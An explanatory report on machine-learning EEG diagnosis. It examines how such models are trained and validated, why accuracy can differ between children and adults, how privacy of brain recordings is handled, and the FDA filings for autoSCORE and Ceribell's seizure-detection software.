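# Machine-learning EEG diagnosis: unequal accuracy between patient groups and the privacy of brain recordings

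## How EEG models are built, tested and supplied with patient data

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The German psychiatrist Hans Berger pioneered it in humans in 1924. St. Louis and Frey (2016), in *Electroencephalography (EEG)*, describe it as particularly useful for patients with suspected seizures, epilepsy or unexplained spells. Traditionally, a neurologist reads the recording by eye, but machine-learning software now does part of that work. Developers train the software by giving it a large set of past recordings with the correct answers and adjusting it until its own answers come close. Regulators have cleared some of this software for sale, and hospitals use it to flag epilepsy, seizures and other brain disorders.

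A hospital that relies on such software should be able to show that the software works about equally well for different patients and on different recording equipment. It should also be able to show that the recordings, most of which were made for the patients' own care, are protected and used for other purposes only within proper limits.

### What the electrodes pick up

The voltages come from pyramidal cells in the cortex and reach the scalp only when a great many of these cells act together. According to Alcala‐Zermeno, Katyal and colleagues (2025) in *Seminar in Epileptology*, an epileptic discharge needs to involve 10 to 20 square centimetres of cortex to show on the scalp, although 2 to 4 square centimetres can sometimes be enough, depending on the location of the source and the thickness of the skull.

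Technologists place the electrodes by the International 10-20 System. They measure the distances between bony landmarks and put electrodes at intervals of 10 or 20 percent along the resulting lines, so the relative positions are the same on small and large heads (Britton, Frey and Hopp, 2016, *Appendix 2. Principles of Digital EEG*). The standard adult set has 21 recording electrodes and a ground.

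Every EEG channel records the voltage difference between two points. The montage is the set of electrode positions used and how their signals are paired into channels. A bipolar montage subtracts each electrode's signal from its neighbour's, while a referential montage subtracts one common reference from every electrode's signal. If a wave reaches two neighbouring electrodes at the same time and with the same amplitude, the subtraction removes it from the bipolar channel. In a referential montage, any brain activity that the reference picks up spreads into the other channels. Britton and colleagues therefore tell EEG readers to confirm any abnormality on more than one montage.

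Much of what the electrodes pick up is artefact, meaning signal from sources other than the brain, such as the heartbeat, muscles or a loose electrode. Artefact can hide many of the epileptiform discharges that specialists look for. In *Quantitative artifact reduction and pharmacologic paralysis improve detection of EEG epileptiform activity*, four epilepsy specialists read recordings from critically ill patients. They found 41.2% of the convincing discharges in the raw recordings, 60.3% after software had reduced the artefact, and 72.1% when drugs had paralysed the patients' muscles.

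An epileptiform discharge, often called a spike, is a brief abnormal waveform that supports a diagnosis of epilepsy. It lasts a fifth of a second or less and typically occurs between seizures. By the American criteria that Alcala‐Zermeno and colleagues cite, a seizure on EEG lasts at least ten seconds and consists of either discharges averaging more than 2.5 per second or a pattern that clearly evolves in frequency, shape or location. Software may be good at detecting discharges but poor at detecting seizures, or the reverse.

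A discharge also doesn't prove that a person has epilepsy. The same authors report discharges in 2.45% of children, 0.93% of adults and 5.96% of elderly people without seizures, though they suspect that misread normal waves inflate these figures. In children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder who have never had a seizure, studies have found epileptiform abnormalities in about 30%, and a perfect spike detector would flag all the children who have them.

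### One recording, from electrode to screen

Lemoine, Toffa and colleagues (2025), in *Improving diagnostic accuracy of routine EEG for epilepsy using deep learning*, describe how a research model, DeepEpilepsy, processes a recording from start to finish. They developed it on 820 routine recordings from one Montreal hospital and tested it on 128 later ones from other patients.

Poor contact between electrode and scalp raises the impedance, the opposition to the flow of current, and degrades the signal. Charpignon, Carrel and colleagues (2023), in *Going beyond the means*, report that hairstyles such as cornrows can interfere with adhesion, and that in some studies Black hair absorbed less of the liquid that carries the current. Their review does not cover AI software, so it is a reasonable inference, but still an inference, that a weak signal leads to a wrong output. Electrode position also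 matters, because the standard array does not cover the underside of the temporal lobes. *Epilepsy Diagnosis When the Routine Ancillary Tests Are Normal* cites a study of 70 patients in which 4% of temporal discharges appeared only on an extra, lower row of electrodes.

The amplifier then enlarges the voltage difference between two electrodes, along with any remaining noise. A patient with a thick skull gets a lower signal-to-noise ratio from the same machine because less of the brain signal reaches the electrodes.

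Filters then reduce very slow and very fast activity, as well as mains hum. Britton and colleagues warn that filters can distort a recording until abnormal waves are no longer recognisable. Filter settings differ between hospitals, which may affect a network more than a human reader. DeepEpilepsy's internal representations varied most at frequencies above 13 Hz and up to 100 Hz, the highest frequency that Montreal's rate of 200 samples per second can capture. The example traces in Alcala‐Zermeno and colleagues' paper use an upper filter of 70 Hz. A hospital that stored its recordings after such a filter would give the model a signal missing part of that range.

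The network also needs labels to learn from. These are often experts' marks on each discharge, and experts disagree. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which is 0 when two readers agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. *Interrater reliability of interictal EEG waveforms in Lennox–Gastaut Syndrome* cites earlier studies with kappas of 0.43 and 0.487 for this kind of task. According to *Moving the field forward*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires three readers for the labels behind any algorithm it approves. Using three readers helps with random disagreement but helps less with errors that all three share, and some errors affect particular patients. Gélisse, Benbadis and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming traps and pitfalls leading to misinterpretation of normal EEG variants*, point out that the normal resting rhythm of children and adolescents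 can look spiky enough to be mistaken for epilepsy, and that waves near a skull defect, usually left by surgery, are sharper and taller than the rest. If readers wrongly label these patterns as epileptic, the network learns to do the same.

Lemoine and colleagues used the treating neurologist's diagnosis at the end of follow-up as their label, rather than marked spikes. This is closer to what a patient wants to know, but a late seizure could have gone unrecorded in patients labelled as not having epilepsy. Their median follow-up in the test set was 62 weeks, compared with about 100 weeks for patients with epilepsy.

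Software cut each recording into overlapping 30-second windows of 19 channels, or 114,000 numbers per window. The network turned each window into a probability of epilepsy, and the median over all windows became the recording's score. Training adjusts the network's internal weights to bring its scores closer to the labels, but doesn't restrict it to using signs of disease. In the Montreal test set, the median age was 37 for recordings from patients with epilepsy and 60 for the others, and the EEG changes with age. A network could therefore do fairly well by estimating age. Age would then be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. DeepEpilepsy did no better than chance in patients over 60, which suggests but doesn't show that it relied on age, because the group had only 44 recordings. All the recordings also came from one hospital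 and one make of machine, so the test could not reveal the effects of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use.

The model flags a recording only when its score passes a threshold. Lemoine and colleagues set theirs at 0.86, the value that best balanced missed cases against false alarms in a separate set of recordings. The same threshold applies to every patient. If one group scores lower for the same disease, for example because its signals are weaker, more of its true cases fall below the threshold and are missed. The most common summary figure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, can hide this because it does not depend on any threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen recording from a patient with epilepsy scores higher than one from a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. DeepEpilepsy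 reached 0.76, the discharges noted in the original EEG reports gave 0.69, and the two together gave 0.83.

In the last step, a neurologist reviews the model's output. Lemoine and colleagues want the output to support the neurologist's decision rather than replace it, because a wrong diagnosis of epilepsy can lead to needless drugs and driving restrictions. The patients most at risk at this step are probably those in hospitals with no experienced EEG reader to overrule a false positive.

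### Measuring accuracy, and comparing groups

Testing a model means comparing its flags with a reference, usually expert reading or a later diagnosis. Each recording then falls into one of four boxes: true positive (TP, abnormal and flagged), false negative (FN, abnormal and missed), true negative (TN, normal and left alone) or false positive (FP, normal but flagged). The measures follow from the counts:

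- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of truly abnormal recordings that the model flags. US regulatory filings call it positive percent agreement when experts are the reference.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of truly normal recordings that the model leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged recordings that are truly abnormal.
- Subgroup gap = the value of any of these measures in one patient group minus its value in another.

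Sensitivity and specificity describe the model on a given kind of patient. Positive predictive value depends as well on prevalence, the share of recordings that are abnormal in the first place:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

A model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would correctly flag 400 of the 500 abnormal recordings in a set of 1,000 from an epilepsy clinic where half are abnormal. It would also wrongly flag 50 of the 500 normal ones, so 89% of its flags would be right. If the model had the same sensitivity and specificity at a general service where 5% of recordings are abnormal, it would flag 40 of the 50 abnormal recordings in a set of 1,000 and 95 of the 950 normal ones, so only 30% of its flags would be right.

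In the Montreal study, Lemoine and colleagues combined DeepEpilepsy with reported discharges. The positive predictive value was 86.7% in the whole test set, where 63% of recordings came from patients with epilepsy. It was 63.6% among patients who had no diagnosis yet at the time of the EEG, of whom 28 in 75 turned out to have epilepsy. Specificity was almost the same in the undiagnosed patients and sensitivity was somewhat lower, so the lower prevalence of epilepsy among them accounts for most of the drop. The counts published for DeepEpilepsy alone do not add up to the number of recordings tested, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The software would be most useful for undiagnosed patients, and the lower figure is the relevant one for them.

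If epilepsy is rarer among a clinic's older patients than its younger ones, a flag is more likely to be wrong in the older group, even when sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. This gap in predictive value matters to patients who are flagged, but it does not by itself show that the model performs worse on one group's recordings. Showing that requires measuring sensitivity and specificity separately in each group.

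Comparing accuracy between groups also requires enough recordings. If sensitivity is around 80% in both children and adults, estimating the difference between them to within five percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 490 abnormal recordings from each group. The entire Montreal test set had 81 recordings from patients with epilepsy. Studies of this size can detect a very large drop in accuracy in one group, but they cannot establish that accuracy is equal in both, so a finding of "no significant difference" is weak reassurance.

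### The same recording as data

The recording is first kept in the hospital record for the patient's care. Any other use, such as research or training a product, is secondary use. The most familiar basis for secondary use is consent, the patient's informed agreement to a stated use, but many datasets do not rely on it. In Montreal, the research ethics board waived consent because the study involved no intervention and minimal risk. There is a reasonable case for the waiver. The researchers wanted every consecutive patient, and asking for consent a year or more later would have lost some of them, probably not at random, making the sample less representative. Giving patients control over their recordings can therefore conflict with making a model accurate across groups.

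If a commercial model runs on the vendor's server, a copy of the recording leaves the hospital. The law and the hospital's contract with the vendor then determine how long the vendor may keep the copy and whether the vendor may use it to improve the product.

A hospital may also share recordings with a research archive. It first de-identifies them by removing names and other identifiers on a set list, such as the Safe Harbor standard in US health privacy rules. The waveform stays because the archive would be useless without it, which leaves room for re-identification, the linking of a de-identified recording back to the person it came from. Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*, compare brain data to a fingerprint and argue that the risk grows when someone combines datasets. They imagine a headband company that trains a model on a public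 epilepsy archive and its own customers' recordings, and ask whether the company could infer which customers had taken part in an epilepsy study. They acknowledge that nobody has demonstrated this on a brain foundation model, but researchers have shown attacks of the same type on EEG classifiers for brain-computer interfaces.

An archived recording may later be used to train a model. An ordinary detector needs labelled recordings, and labels are slow and expensive to make. Developers now pretrain EEG foundation models on unlabelled recordings by hiding a short stretch of signal and having the model predict it from what comes before and after. They repeat this many thousands of times, then adapt the model to particular tasks. This makes old archives with patchy labels valuable. Hanley and colleagues contrast the roughly 80 hours of EEG that might train a traditional epilepsy detector with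 the more than 40,000 hours of scalp and implanted-electrode recordings used to train one foundation model, BrainWave. A recording from a single clinic visit can therefore contribute to products that nobody had in mind when it was made. Deleting the file later does not remove its influence from the finished model. It is still unknown whether such a model can be made to reproduce an individual's recording.

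### What counts as assurance

Assurance is evidence, supplied before and during use, that a stated claim about performance or data protection is true. The claim must be specific enough to be proved false. "Suitable for all ages" is too vague, but a tester can work out which recordings to collect from a claim such as "Sensitivity in children is within five points of sensitivity in adults, on this hospital's equipment". A claim about data, for example that the vendor deletes each recording after thirty days and trains nothing on it, requires different evidence: contract terms, access logs and an inspection of what is on the server. Both kinds of evidence can go out of date, because hospitals replace amplifiers and start referring different patients, and vendors update their models and revise their terms. A result from before the purchase therefore needs checking again once the software is in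 use.

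## autoSCORE: accuracy in children and adults in a cleared EEG reader

autoSCORE is a program that reads EEGs and marks the stretches it scores as abnormal. The Norwegian company Holberg EEG makes it, and neurologists use it inside EEG-viewing software from the US company Natus. The FDA (2024) cleared it for sale under the file number K231068, and the FDA (2025) cleared version 2.0, which adds long recordings, under K243743. Each file contains Holberg's own summary of its tests. In the first, Holberg reported accuracy separately for children and adults, and in the two largest test sets the program missed a clearly larger share of the abnormal recordings in children.

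Holberg and its academic partners first published the model as SCORE-AI. In *Automated Interpretation of Clinical Electroencephalograms Using Artificial Intelligence*, Tveit, Aurlien and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on 30,493 recordings annotated by 17 experts. They tested it on 100 recordings read by 11 experts, 9,785 recordings from a single hospital, and 60 recordings from patients whose typical episodes doctors had captured on video. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across the types of abnormality, and the model was about as accurate as human experts. The median age in the training set was 25.3, so about half the recordings came from people aged 25 or younger. A general shortage of young patients therefore probably does not explain the lower sensitivity in children, although the training set may still have included few babies.

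### How the program labels a recording

The viewing software passes autoSCORE the EEG, the electrode labels and the patient's age and gender. The network returns a probability that the recording is abnormal. The screen shows "Normal" for probabilities up to 11.5%, "Probable Normal" up to 50.9%, "Probable Abnormal" up to 73.5%, and "Abnormal" above that. Holberg counted both abnormal labels as a flag when it calculated sensitivity and specificity, so those figures are based on the 50.9% threshold, which is the same at every age.

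The network also gives a probability for each of four types of abnormality. Epileptiform discharges can be focal (from one region) or generalised (across the brain), and non-epileptiform changes, mainly slowing of the normal rhythms, can be focal or diffuse. When a type passes its own threshold, the program marks the relevant stretches, but only in recordings it has scored as abnormal. An abnormal recording that the program misses therefore reaches the neurologist with no markers and a label of normal or probably normal.

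Holberg has locked the model, so it does not learn from the recordings it analyzes, and version 2.0 uses the same model as the previous version. The 2024 clearance covers routine recordings from patients over three months old. It excludes newborns, intensive care, home recordings and electrodes inside the skull. Version 2.0 adds home recordings and, for patients aged two and over, recordings longer than four hours. Neither version detects seizures or gives a diagnosis, and the neurologist must review the EEG and reach an independent conclusion. Holberg lists no restrictions on patients other than age.

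### What the FDA asks about patient groups

Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer must show that the new device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Holberg chose two predicates, encevis and Persyst 13, which both mark spikes. Because the route compares devices, a product can pass while working better for adults than for children.

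In its draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the FDA recommends that labelling explain performance across important subgroups, generally including sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, geographic site and data collection equipment. If a device has several thresholds, the manufacturer should give subgroup results for each. The agency reasons that a good overall figure can hide poor performance in one group, which could make the device unsafe for that group. It adds that telling users about a serious weakness in one group may not be enough to control the risk. The FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025) also highlights the recommendations to plan the subgroup analysis in advance and to validate on data from different sites than the training data.

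The draft guidance does not bind manufacturers. In FDA guidance "should" means recommended, and this document is not yet final. It was on the second-tier list in FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* on 2 October 2026 that finalising it had become a top priority for the next 12 months, so it was still a draft 21 months after publication. Holberg submitted both of its applications before the draft came out and broke no rule by falling short of it. The draft is still a fair guide to what a hospital would want to know about autoSCORE.

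### The results by age

Holberg validated the first version in five parts. Parts 1, 2 and 5 compared the program with human readers, and Parts 3 and 4 compared it with the predicates. "Children" in these results means everyone under 22.

| Test set | Who decided what was abnormal | Sensitivity, adults | Sensitivity, children | Specificity, adults | Specificity, children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
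| Part 1: 4,850 recordings, one centre | One reader per recording | 85.0% (83.1–86.8) | 71.6% (65.9–77.1) | 89.2% | 95.8% |
| Part 5: 1,315 recordings, two centres | One reader per recording | 90.5% (87.6–93.2) | 79.7% (72.8–86.2) | 84.6% | 95.7% |
| Part 2: 100 recordings | Consensus of 11 readers | 100% | 100% | 84.0% | 94.4% |

Brackets show 95% confidence intervals. In Part 1, sensitivity differs between the subgroups by 13.4 percentage points, and judging from the published intervals, the true gap is probably between about 7 and 19 points. In Part 5, the gap is 10.8 points, with a range of roughly 3 to 18. Chance is unlikely to explain either gap.

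Part 1 included 1,490 children, and readers judged 16% of their recordings abnormal, or about 238. The program's sensitivity in children was 71.6%, so it missed about 68 of these abnormal recordings. At its adult sensitivity it would have missed about 36, or about 32 fewer. The same calculation for Part 5, which had 138 abnormal recordings in children, gives a difference of 15 missed recordings.

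The results of Part 2 look reassuring, but the sample is small. The published percentages are consistent with 25 abnormal recordings in children, all of them flagged. Holberg gives the confidence interval for that sensitivity as 100% to 100%, which is an artefact of bootstrap resampling. The method repeatedly draws samples from the original recordings, and because those contain no misses, no resample can contain one. An exact calculation puts the lower limit at about 86%.

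If autoSCORE misses an abnormal recording, a neurologist may still catch it, because one is supposed to read every EEG. But that safeguard is weaker in areas that have no EEG experts, and ISRCTN's *Evaluation of autoSCORE* (2022), the study's entry in a public trial registry, lists bringing EEG diagnosis to those areas as a benefit.

### Does low prevalence explain it?

Holberg notes in a footnote to both lower figures that low prevalence (16% in Part 1 and 29.6% in Part 5) can affect the results.

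The lower prevalence of abnormal recordings among children, which the footnote cites, explains their lower positive predictive value. It doesn't directly explain their lower sensitivity, because sensitivity depends only on the abnormal recordings. In Part 1, positive predictive value was 76.3% in children and 86.2% in adults. The published rates imply that about 44% of the adult recordings were abnormal. If the same share of the children's recordings had been abnormal, their positive predictive value would have been about 93%, higher than the adults'.

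There are indirect routes, though, and labelling errors could be a large one. A single reader labelled each recording in Parts 1 and 5, and readers sometimes call a normal EEG abnormal. If they do this with 3% of truly normal recordings at any age, these mistakes would make up about 16% of the children's "abnormal" recordings in Part 1 but only 4% of the adults', because most of the children were normal. A program that correctly left these recordings unflagged would have a lower measured sensitivity, and the drop would be much larger in children. Even if its real sensitivity were the same in both groups, it would measure 85% in adults and about 74% in children, which is most of the gap. The 3% is only an assumption. In Part 5 the same assumption produces a gap of about 4 points, where Holberg measured 10.8, so errors at that rate would not fully explain the difference.

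The result from Part 2 gives this explanation some support. Eleven readers make fewer labelling mistakes than one, and the program detected all 25 of the children's recordings that they labelled abnormal. If its sensitivity on those recordings had really been 71.6%, the chance of detecting all 25 would have been about 1 in 4,000. But a consensus also tends to exclude subtle abnormalities, because most readers rarely agree that a doubtful recording is abnormal. The program probably did better both because the labels were more accurate and because the cases were easier.

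Case mix could also differ between children and adults within Parts 1 and 5. A hospital that sends many healthy children for an EEG may find mostly mild abnormalities among them. Results by type of abnormality for each age group would help show whether case mix differed, but Holberg published only combined figures for all ages, saying it had found no significant age-related differences. In those figures, some types were much harder for the program to identify than others. In Part 1, sensitivity was 62.5% for focal epileptiform abnormalities, and only 35.8% of the program's flags for that type agreed with the reader.

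### A threshold that is too high for children

Specificity was higher in children in all three sets. A higher threshold would produce both this and the lower sensitivity, so the program may simply be less likely to flag a child.

The diagnostic odds ratio provides a rough check. It is the odds of a flag among abnormal recordings divided by the odds of a flag among normal ones, and it changes relatively little when the threshold moves. It is about 47 for adults and 57 for children in Part 1, and 52 and 87 in Part 5. By this measure, the model separates abnormal from normal recordings at least as well in children as in adults. That would be helpful because a manufacturer can change a threshold far more easily than it can retrain a network.

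Prevalence may matter here too, through the training data. Holberg's 2025 summary lists the patient's age as an input to autoSCORE but doesn't explain how the network uses it. If a smaller share of children than adults in the training set had abnormal recordings, the network could have learned to use age as a shortcut and lower its score for young patients. The FDA draft warns of this pattern, but it is only a guess that autoSCORE follows it.

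Whether lowering children's scores would be a fault is also debatable. If children's recordings are abnormal less often than adults', a lower score for a borderline child is the more accurate probability. But if the program is used at a specialist epilepsy centre where most children have abnormal recordings, the scores would be too low for the children most likely to be ill.

Holberg could settle much of this with recordings it has already scored. The most direct test is to rerun the children's recordings with an adult age entered and see whether the scores rise. Plotting sensitivity against specificity at every threshold, in separate age bands, would show whether a different threshold closes the gap. The bands need to be narrow because the present group runs from three months to 21 years. A panel could also reread the roughly 68 recordings the program missed in Part 1, mixed with others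 and without the program's output, so that the readers could not tell which ones it had missed. If the panel called most of the missed recordings normal, the original labels were at fault.

If the scores of normal and abnormal recordings follow bell curves of equal width, lowering the threshold enough to raise sensitivity in Part 1's children to 85% would reduce specificity to about 90%. The program would then find the 32 extra abnormal recordings but wrongly flag about 75 more normal ones. Holberg might well reject that change. In its 2025 summary, it writes that clinicians generally consider avoiding false positives more critical than avoiding false negatives, and it cites work on the harm that over-read EEGs cause. By that standard the program serves adults worse, since it wrongly flagged 15.4% of normal adults in Part 5 and 4.3% of normal children. But a hospital that uses autoSCORE to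 decide which recordings to read first, or how carefully, would worry more about missed abnormal recordings.

### The 2025 filing: 80 recordings and no significant difference

Holberg tested version 2.0 on 40 long recordings from hospital monitoring and 40 from patients at home. Three experts decided by consensus which were abnormal. The published rates are consistent with the software correctly flagging 63 of the 68 abnormal recordings and wrongly flagging 2 of the 12 normal ones. Holberg reports that subgroup analyses found "no significant differences" between adults and children, but the public summary contains no accuracy figures by age.

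The test had little chance of finding a significant difference between children and adults. Holberg's chart of the sample suggests that each group supplied about 34 of the 68 abnormal recordings, and the program missed five. With an even split, if all five had come from children, sensitivity would have been 85% in children and 100% in adults. Fisher's exact test, a standard choice for counts this small, would then have given a p-value of 0.053, just above the usual cut-off for significance. So even a gap of almost 15 points, larger than the one in Part 1, would not have counted as significant. The test was weaker still for specificity because, with six normal recordings in each group, even four false alarms in one group and none in the other would not have been significant.

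A standard formula gives the number of abnormal recordings that each group needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the sensitivities in the two groups, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Detecting a difference between 85% and 75% takes about 250 abnormal recordings in each group, and detecting one between 85% and 80% takes about 900. With 34 in each group, sensitivity would have to fall from 95% in adults to about 71% in children for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the gap from Part 1 was the same in long recordings, the test had about a one in four chance of detecting it.

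Version 2.0 contains the same model, so the earlier, larger test is still better evidence than the newer result on how accuracy differs by age.

Holberg attributes the small sample to the effort of reading long EEGs, which is reasonable. The 100-recording set in Part 2 was kept small for a similar reason. According to the protocol filed with ISRCTN, the investigators simulated how much overall accuracy would vary with sample size, found little benefit above 100 recordings, and stopped there to limit the readers' workload. They planned to include 20 abnormal recordings from children under 16. That sample may be enough to estimate accuracy across all patients, but it is far too small to compare accuracy by age.

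### The comparison with encevis

Holberg also had to show that autoSCORE was equivalent to the predicate devices, and it appears to perform much better than they do. In Part 3, its specificity for epileptiform abnormalities was 87.1%, compared with 27.2% for encevis. In Part 4, its specificity was 96.4%, compared with 10.7% for encevis and 3.6% for Persyst 13.

Most of that margin comes from how Holberg scored the older programs. They mark individual spikes and do not judge whole recordings, so Holberg counted a recording as positive if the program had placed even one marker. If a spike detector places an average of one false marker an hour, at random, a normal half-hour recording has about a 61% chance of having none, a two-hour recording 14% and a four-hour recording 2%. In the 2025 test, on segments of two to four hours, encevis flagged all 80 recordings, for a sensitivity of 100% and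 a specificity of zero. In practice, neurologists look at the markers and dismiss the false ones.

Comparing the programs by individual markers is fairer than comparing them by whole recordings. On the 58 recordings in Part 4, the experts agreed with 39% of autoSCORE's epileptiform markers and 26% of encevis's, and the confidence intervals overlap. autoSCORE is probably more precise, but by a much smaller margin than the results for whole recordings suggest. Holberg could also have raised the number of markers needed to count a recording as positive, so that both programs had the same sensitivity, and then compared their specificity.

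There is even less comparison data for children. The FDA cleared the spike detection in encevis for adults only, so Persyst 13 is the relevant predicate for younger patients. Holberg tested Persyst 13 only in Part 4, which had 13 children, and does not report their results separately. Based on the published rates, only three of the 13 had epileptiform abnormalities.

### Race, ethnicity and equipment

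Neither summary gives the patients' race or ethnicity, or the type of amplifier used. Holberg counts the men and women in the first validation but doesn't report accuracy by gender, although gender is one of the model's inputs. For the 100 recordings in Part 2, the FDA file lists 61 women and 39 men, but Tveit and colleagues list 61 men, so one of them presumably swapped the columns.

Holberg is not unusual in this. The trade publication Xtalks cites a review in which only 3.6% of approvals for AI devices reported race or ethnicity. In the ISRCTN entry, the investigators write that there is "no scientific reason" to think that ethnicity, geographical origin or recording software influences the results, but that they still used EEGs from different regions to avoid any such bias.

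The claim is plausible if it is about the brain, since nobody expects a spike to look different because of a patient's ethnicity. But hair, electrodes and filters also affect the signal, and they vary between patient groups or hospitals. Combining recordings from several hospitals makes the overall figure more representative, but only separate results for each hospital would reveal a difference between them. The 100 recordings came from hospitals in Norway, Denmark and the United States, with 75 from the Norwegian and Danish hospitals, which had also contributed EEGs to the model's training database.

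The first version of autoSCORE worked only with Natus's NeuroWorks software. In July 2026, Natus (2026) announced that it had added autoSCORE to a second product, BRAIN QUICK, which makes differences in recording equipment more important in practice. A hospital that records with different amplifiers or filters cannot tell from either FDA file how well the program works on its own signals.

Anonymisation makes some of these gaps hard to fill afterwards. The hospitals removed patient details from the recordings before sending them to Holberg, and for the 2025 test they left only age and gender. According to the protocol in the ISRCTN record, this removed the need for individual consent. Holberg adds in its 2024 summary that it took out the clinical data to avoid bias, presumably because such details could sway the assessment. Anonymisation also removed any record of ethnicity that the hospitals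 had held, so the recordings can't be used to check for bias between ethnic groups. The gap between children and adults could be found only because the recordings still included age.

Comparing accuracy between groups is sometimes compatible with protecting patients' privacy. An amplifier's make and model reveal very little about a patient and could usually stay in the file. For ethnicity, a hospital could run the program on its own recordings before anonymising them, compare the groups itself, and send the manufacturer only each group's counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. If a group is so small that even these counts might identify someone, several hospitals could combine theirs first.

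## Ceribell: seizure detection from a ten-electrode headband

Ceribell, a California company, sells an EEG system for intensive care units and emergency departments, where seizures are easy to miss. Its *Form 10-K* for 2024, an annual report to investors, cites an estimate that up to 92% of seizures in intensive care are non-convulsive, meaning the patient does not visibly shake. Only an EEG can confirm them, and a conventional EEG needs a technician to attach the electrodes and a neurologist to read the result. Ceribell (2026) reported 647 active accounts at the end of 2025.

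The Ceribell system uses about half the usual number of electrodes. Ceribell has gained clearance for progressively younger patients and has published its accuracy by age, but since late 2025 it has used the combined results for all patients to decide whether its software meets the pass mark.

### What the headband records and what it leaves out

With about an hour of training, a nurse or other non-specialist can fit the disposable headband in minutes. A pocket-sized recorder sends the signal to a web portal, where a neurologist can watch it remotely and software called Clarity scans it for seizures.

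The software calculates the seizure burden, the share of a moving five-minute window spent in seizure. It sends a "Frequent" alert at 10% (30 seconds of seizure), an "Abundant" alert at 50% (two and a half minutes) and a "Continuous" alert at 90% (four and a half minutes). An alert can come several minutes after the seizure begins.

FDA (2023) published the electrode positions in its file on Ceribell's status epilepticus monitor. Five electrodes run along each side of the head, from the forehead past the ear to the back. They form a bipolar montage with four channels per side, or eight in all. The standard 10-20 array has another nine positions on the top of the head:

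| Row, front to back | In the headband | Left out | Cortex beneath the missing electrodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | Fp1, Fp2 | None | |
| Frontal | F7, F8 | F3, Fz, F4 | Upper frontal lobes |
| Central | T3, T4 | C3, Cz, C4 | Strips controlling movement and touch |
| Parietal | T5, T6 | P3, Pz, P4 | Upper parietal lobes |
| Back of the head | O1, O2 | None | |

The headband should detect seizures that involve much of both hemispheres and those that start in the outer temporal lobe. It could miss a seizure that stays near the top of the head, such as one in the part of the motor cortex that controls the leg. Staff might notice the leg jerking, but not if the patient is sedated or paralysed by drugs. Patients with an injury, tumour or recent operation near the top of the head are probably most at risk of a missed seizure. Comparing accuracy by age or sex would not reveal this risk.

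Ceribell writes in its annual report that it believes its evidence, which includes over 110 peer-reviewed papers and conference abstracts, shows that its recordings are equal in quality to conventional EEG. That could be true at the headband's ten electrode positions, but it wouldn't show what happens at the other nine positions used in conventional EEG.

The test for the software's first clearance in 2019 (K191301) provides a better comparison. The consultancy Innolitics has republished its summary. Ceribell took full-montage recordings from 60 adults, 30 in intensive care at one hospital and 30 in epilepsy monitoring at another. Neurologists marked the seizures, presumably using all the channels, and Ceribell then ran its software, which uses fewer electrodes. Sensitivity at the Frequent level was 94.7%, so few of the marked seizures can have been undetectable with the smaller set of electrodes.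 But the sample was small, and the summary does not give the location of the seizures.

Ceribell's later tests in adults and older children cannot show whether the headband misses seizures that its electrodes don't pick up, because the tests used recordings from the headband itself. The experts reviewed the same eight channels as the software, so a seizure absent from those channels would not appear in the reference and could not count as a miss.

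### Ten out of ten

In 2023, the FDA cleared a separate program that diagnoses electrographic status epilepticus in adults (K223504). The condition is defined as a seizure on the EEG lasting at least ten minutes without a break, or seizures that fill at least 20% of any hour. Ceribell collected a year of its recordings from six hospitals and excluded only patients under 18, leaving 350 adults. Expert reviewers found status epilepticus in ten of them.

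The program detected all ten and wrongly flagged 21 of the other 340 patients, for a specificity of 94%. Of its 31 positive results, 10 were correct, a positive predictive value of 32%. This figure understates the program's performance, because 19 of the 21 wrongly flagged patients had shorter seizures or other epileptiform activity.

The uncertainty about sensitivity is much larger. If the true sensitivity is p, the chance of detecting ten cases out of ten is p multiplied by itself ten times. The exact method sets the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval at the value of p for which that chance is 2.5%:

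p¹⁰ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.69

A program that misses three cases in ten could therefore still have produced this result, though that would be unlikely. Ceribell also published a bootstrap interval, which ran from 100% to 100% for the same reason as in Holberg's test of autoSCORE. Ceribell acknowledged the limits of that method in so small a sample and added the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals, which start at 72% and 78%. Ten cases are too few for a useful comparison of men with women or younger adults with older ones.

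Ceribell argues that a missed case leaves the patient no worse off than under standard care, where a neurologist can take 12 to 24 hours to read the EEG. This is fair for a hospital that would otherwise have no EEG overnight. The argument is weaker if staff delay an available full EEG because of a negative result, or withhold drugs they would have given on suspicion.

### Results by age

In April 2025, the FDA lowered the minimum age for Ceribell's seizure software from 18 years to one year (FDA, 2025; K241589). Ceribell had tested the software on 1,701 patients from ordinary hospital use, with no exclusions, and counted a seizure when at least two of three experts agreed. In November, the FDA cleared a version for newborns and infants, which Ceribell had tested on 713 patients. Innolitics' *Ceribell Infant Seizure Detection Software* (2025) reproduces the FDA file for that version (K252070).

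The June 2026 clearance (K260998), reproduced in Innolitics' *Ceribell Neurology Review Software* (2026), is for a different product, which reduces artefact and marks epileptiform abnormalities for neurologists. One of its two predicates was autoSCORE. Ceribell tested the marking on 1,362 patients aged one year and over.

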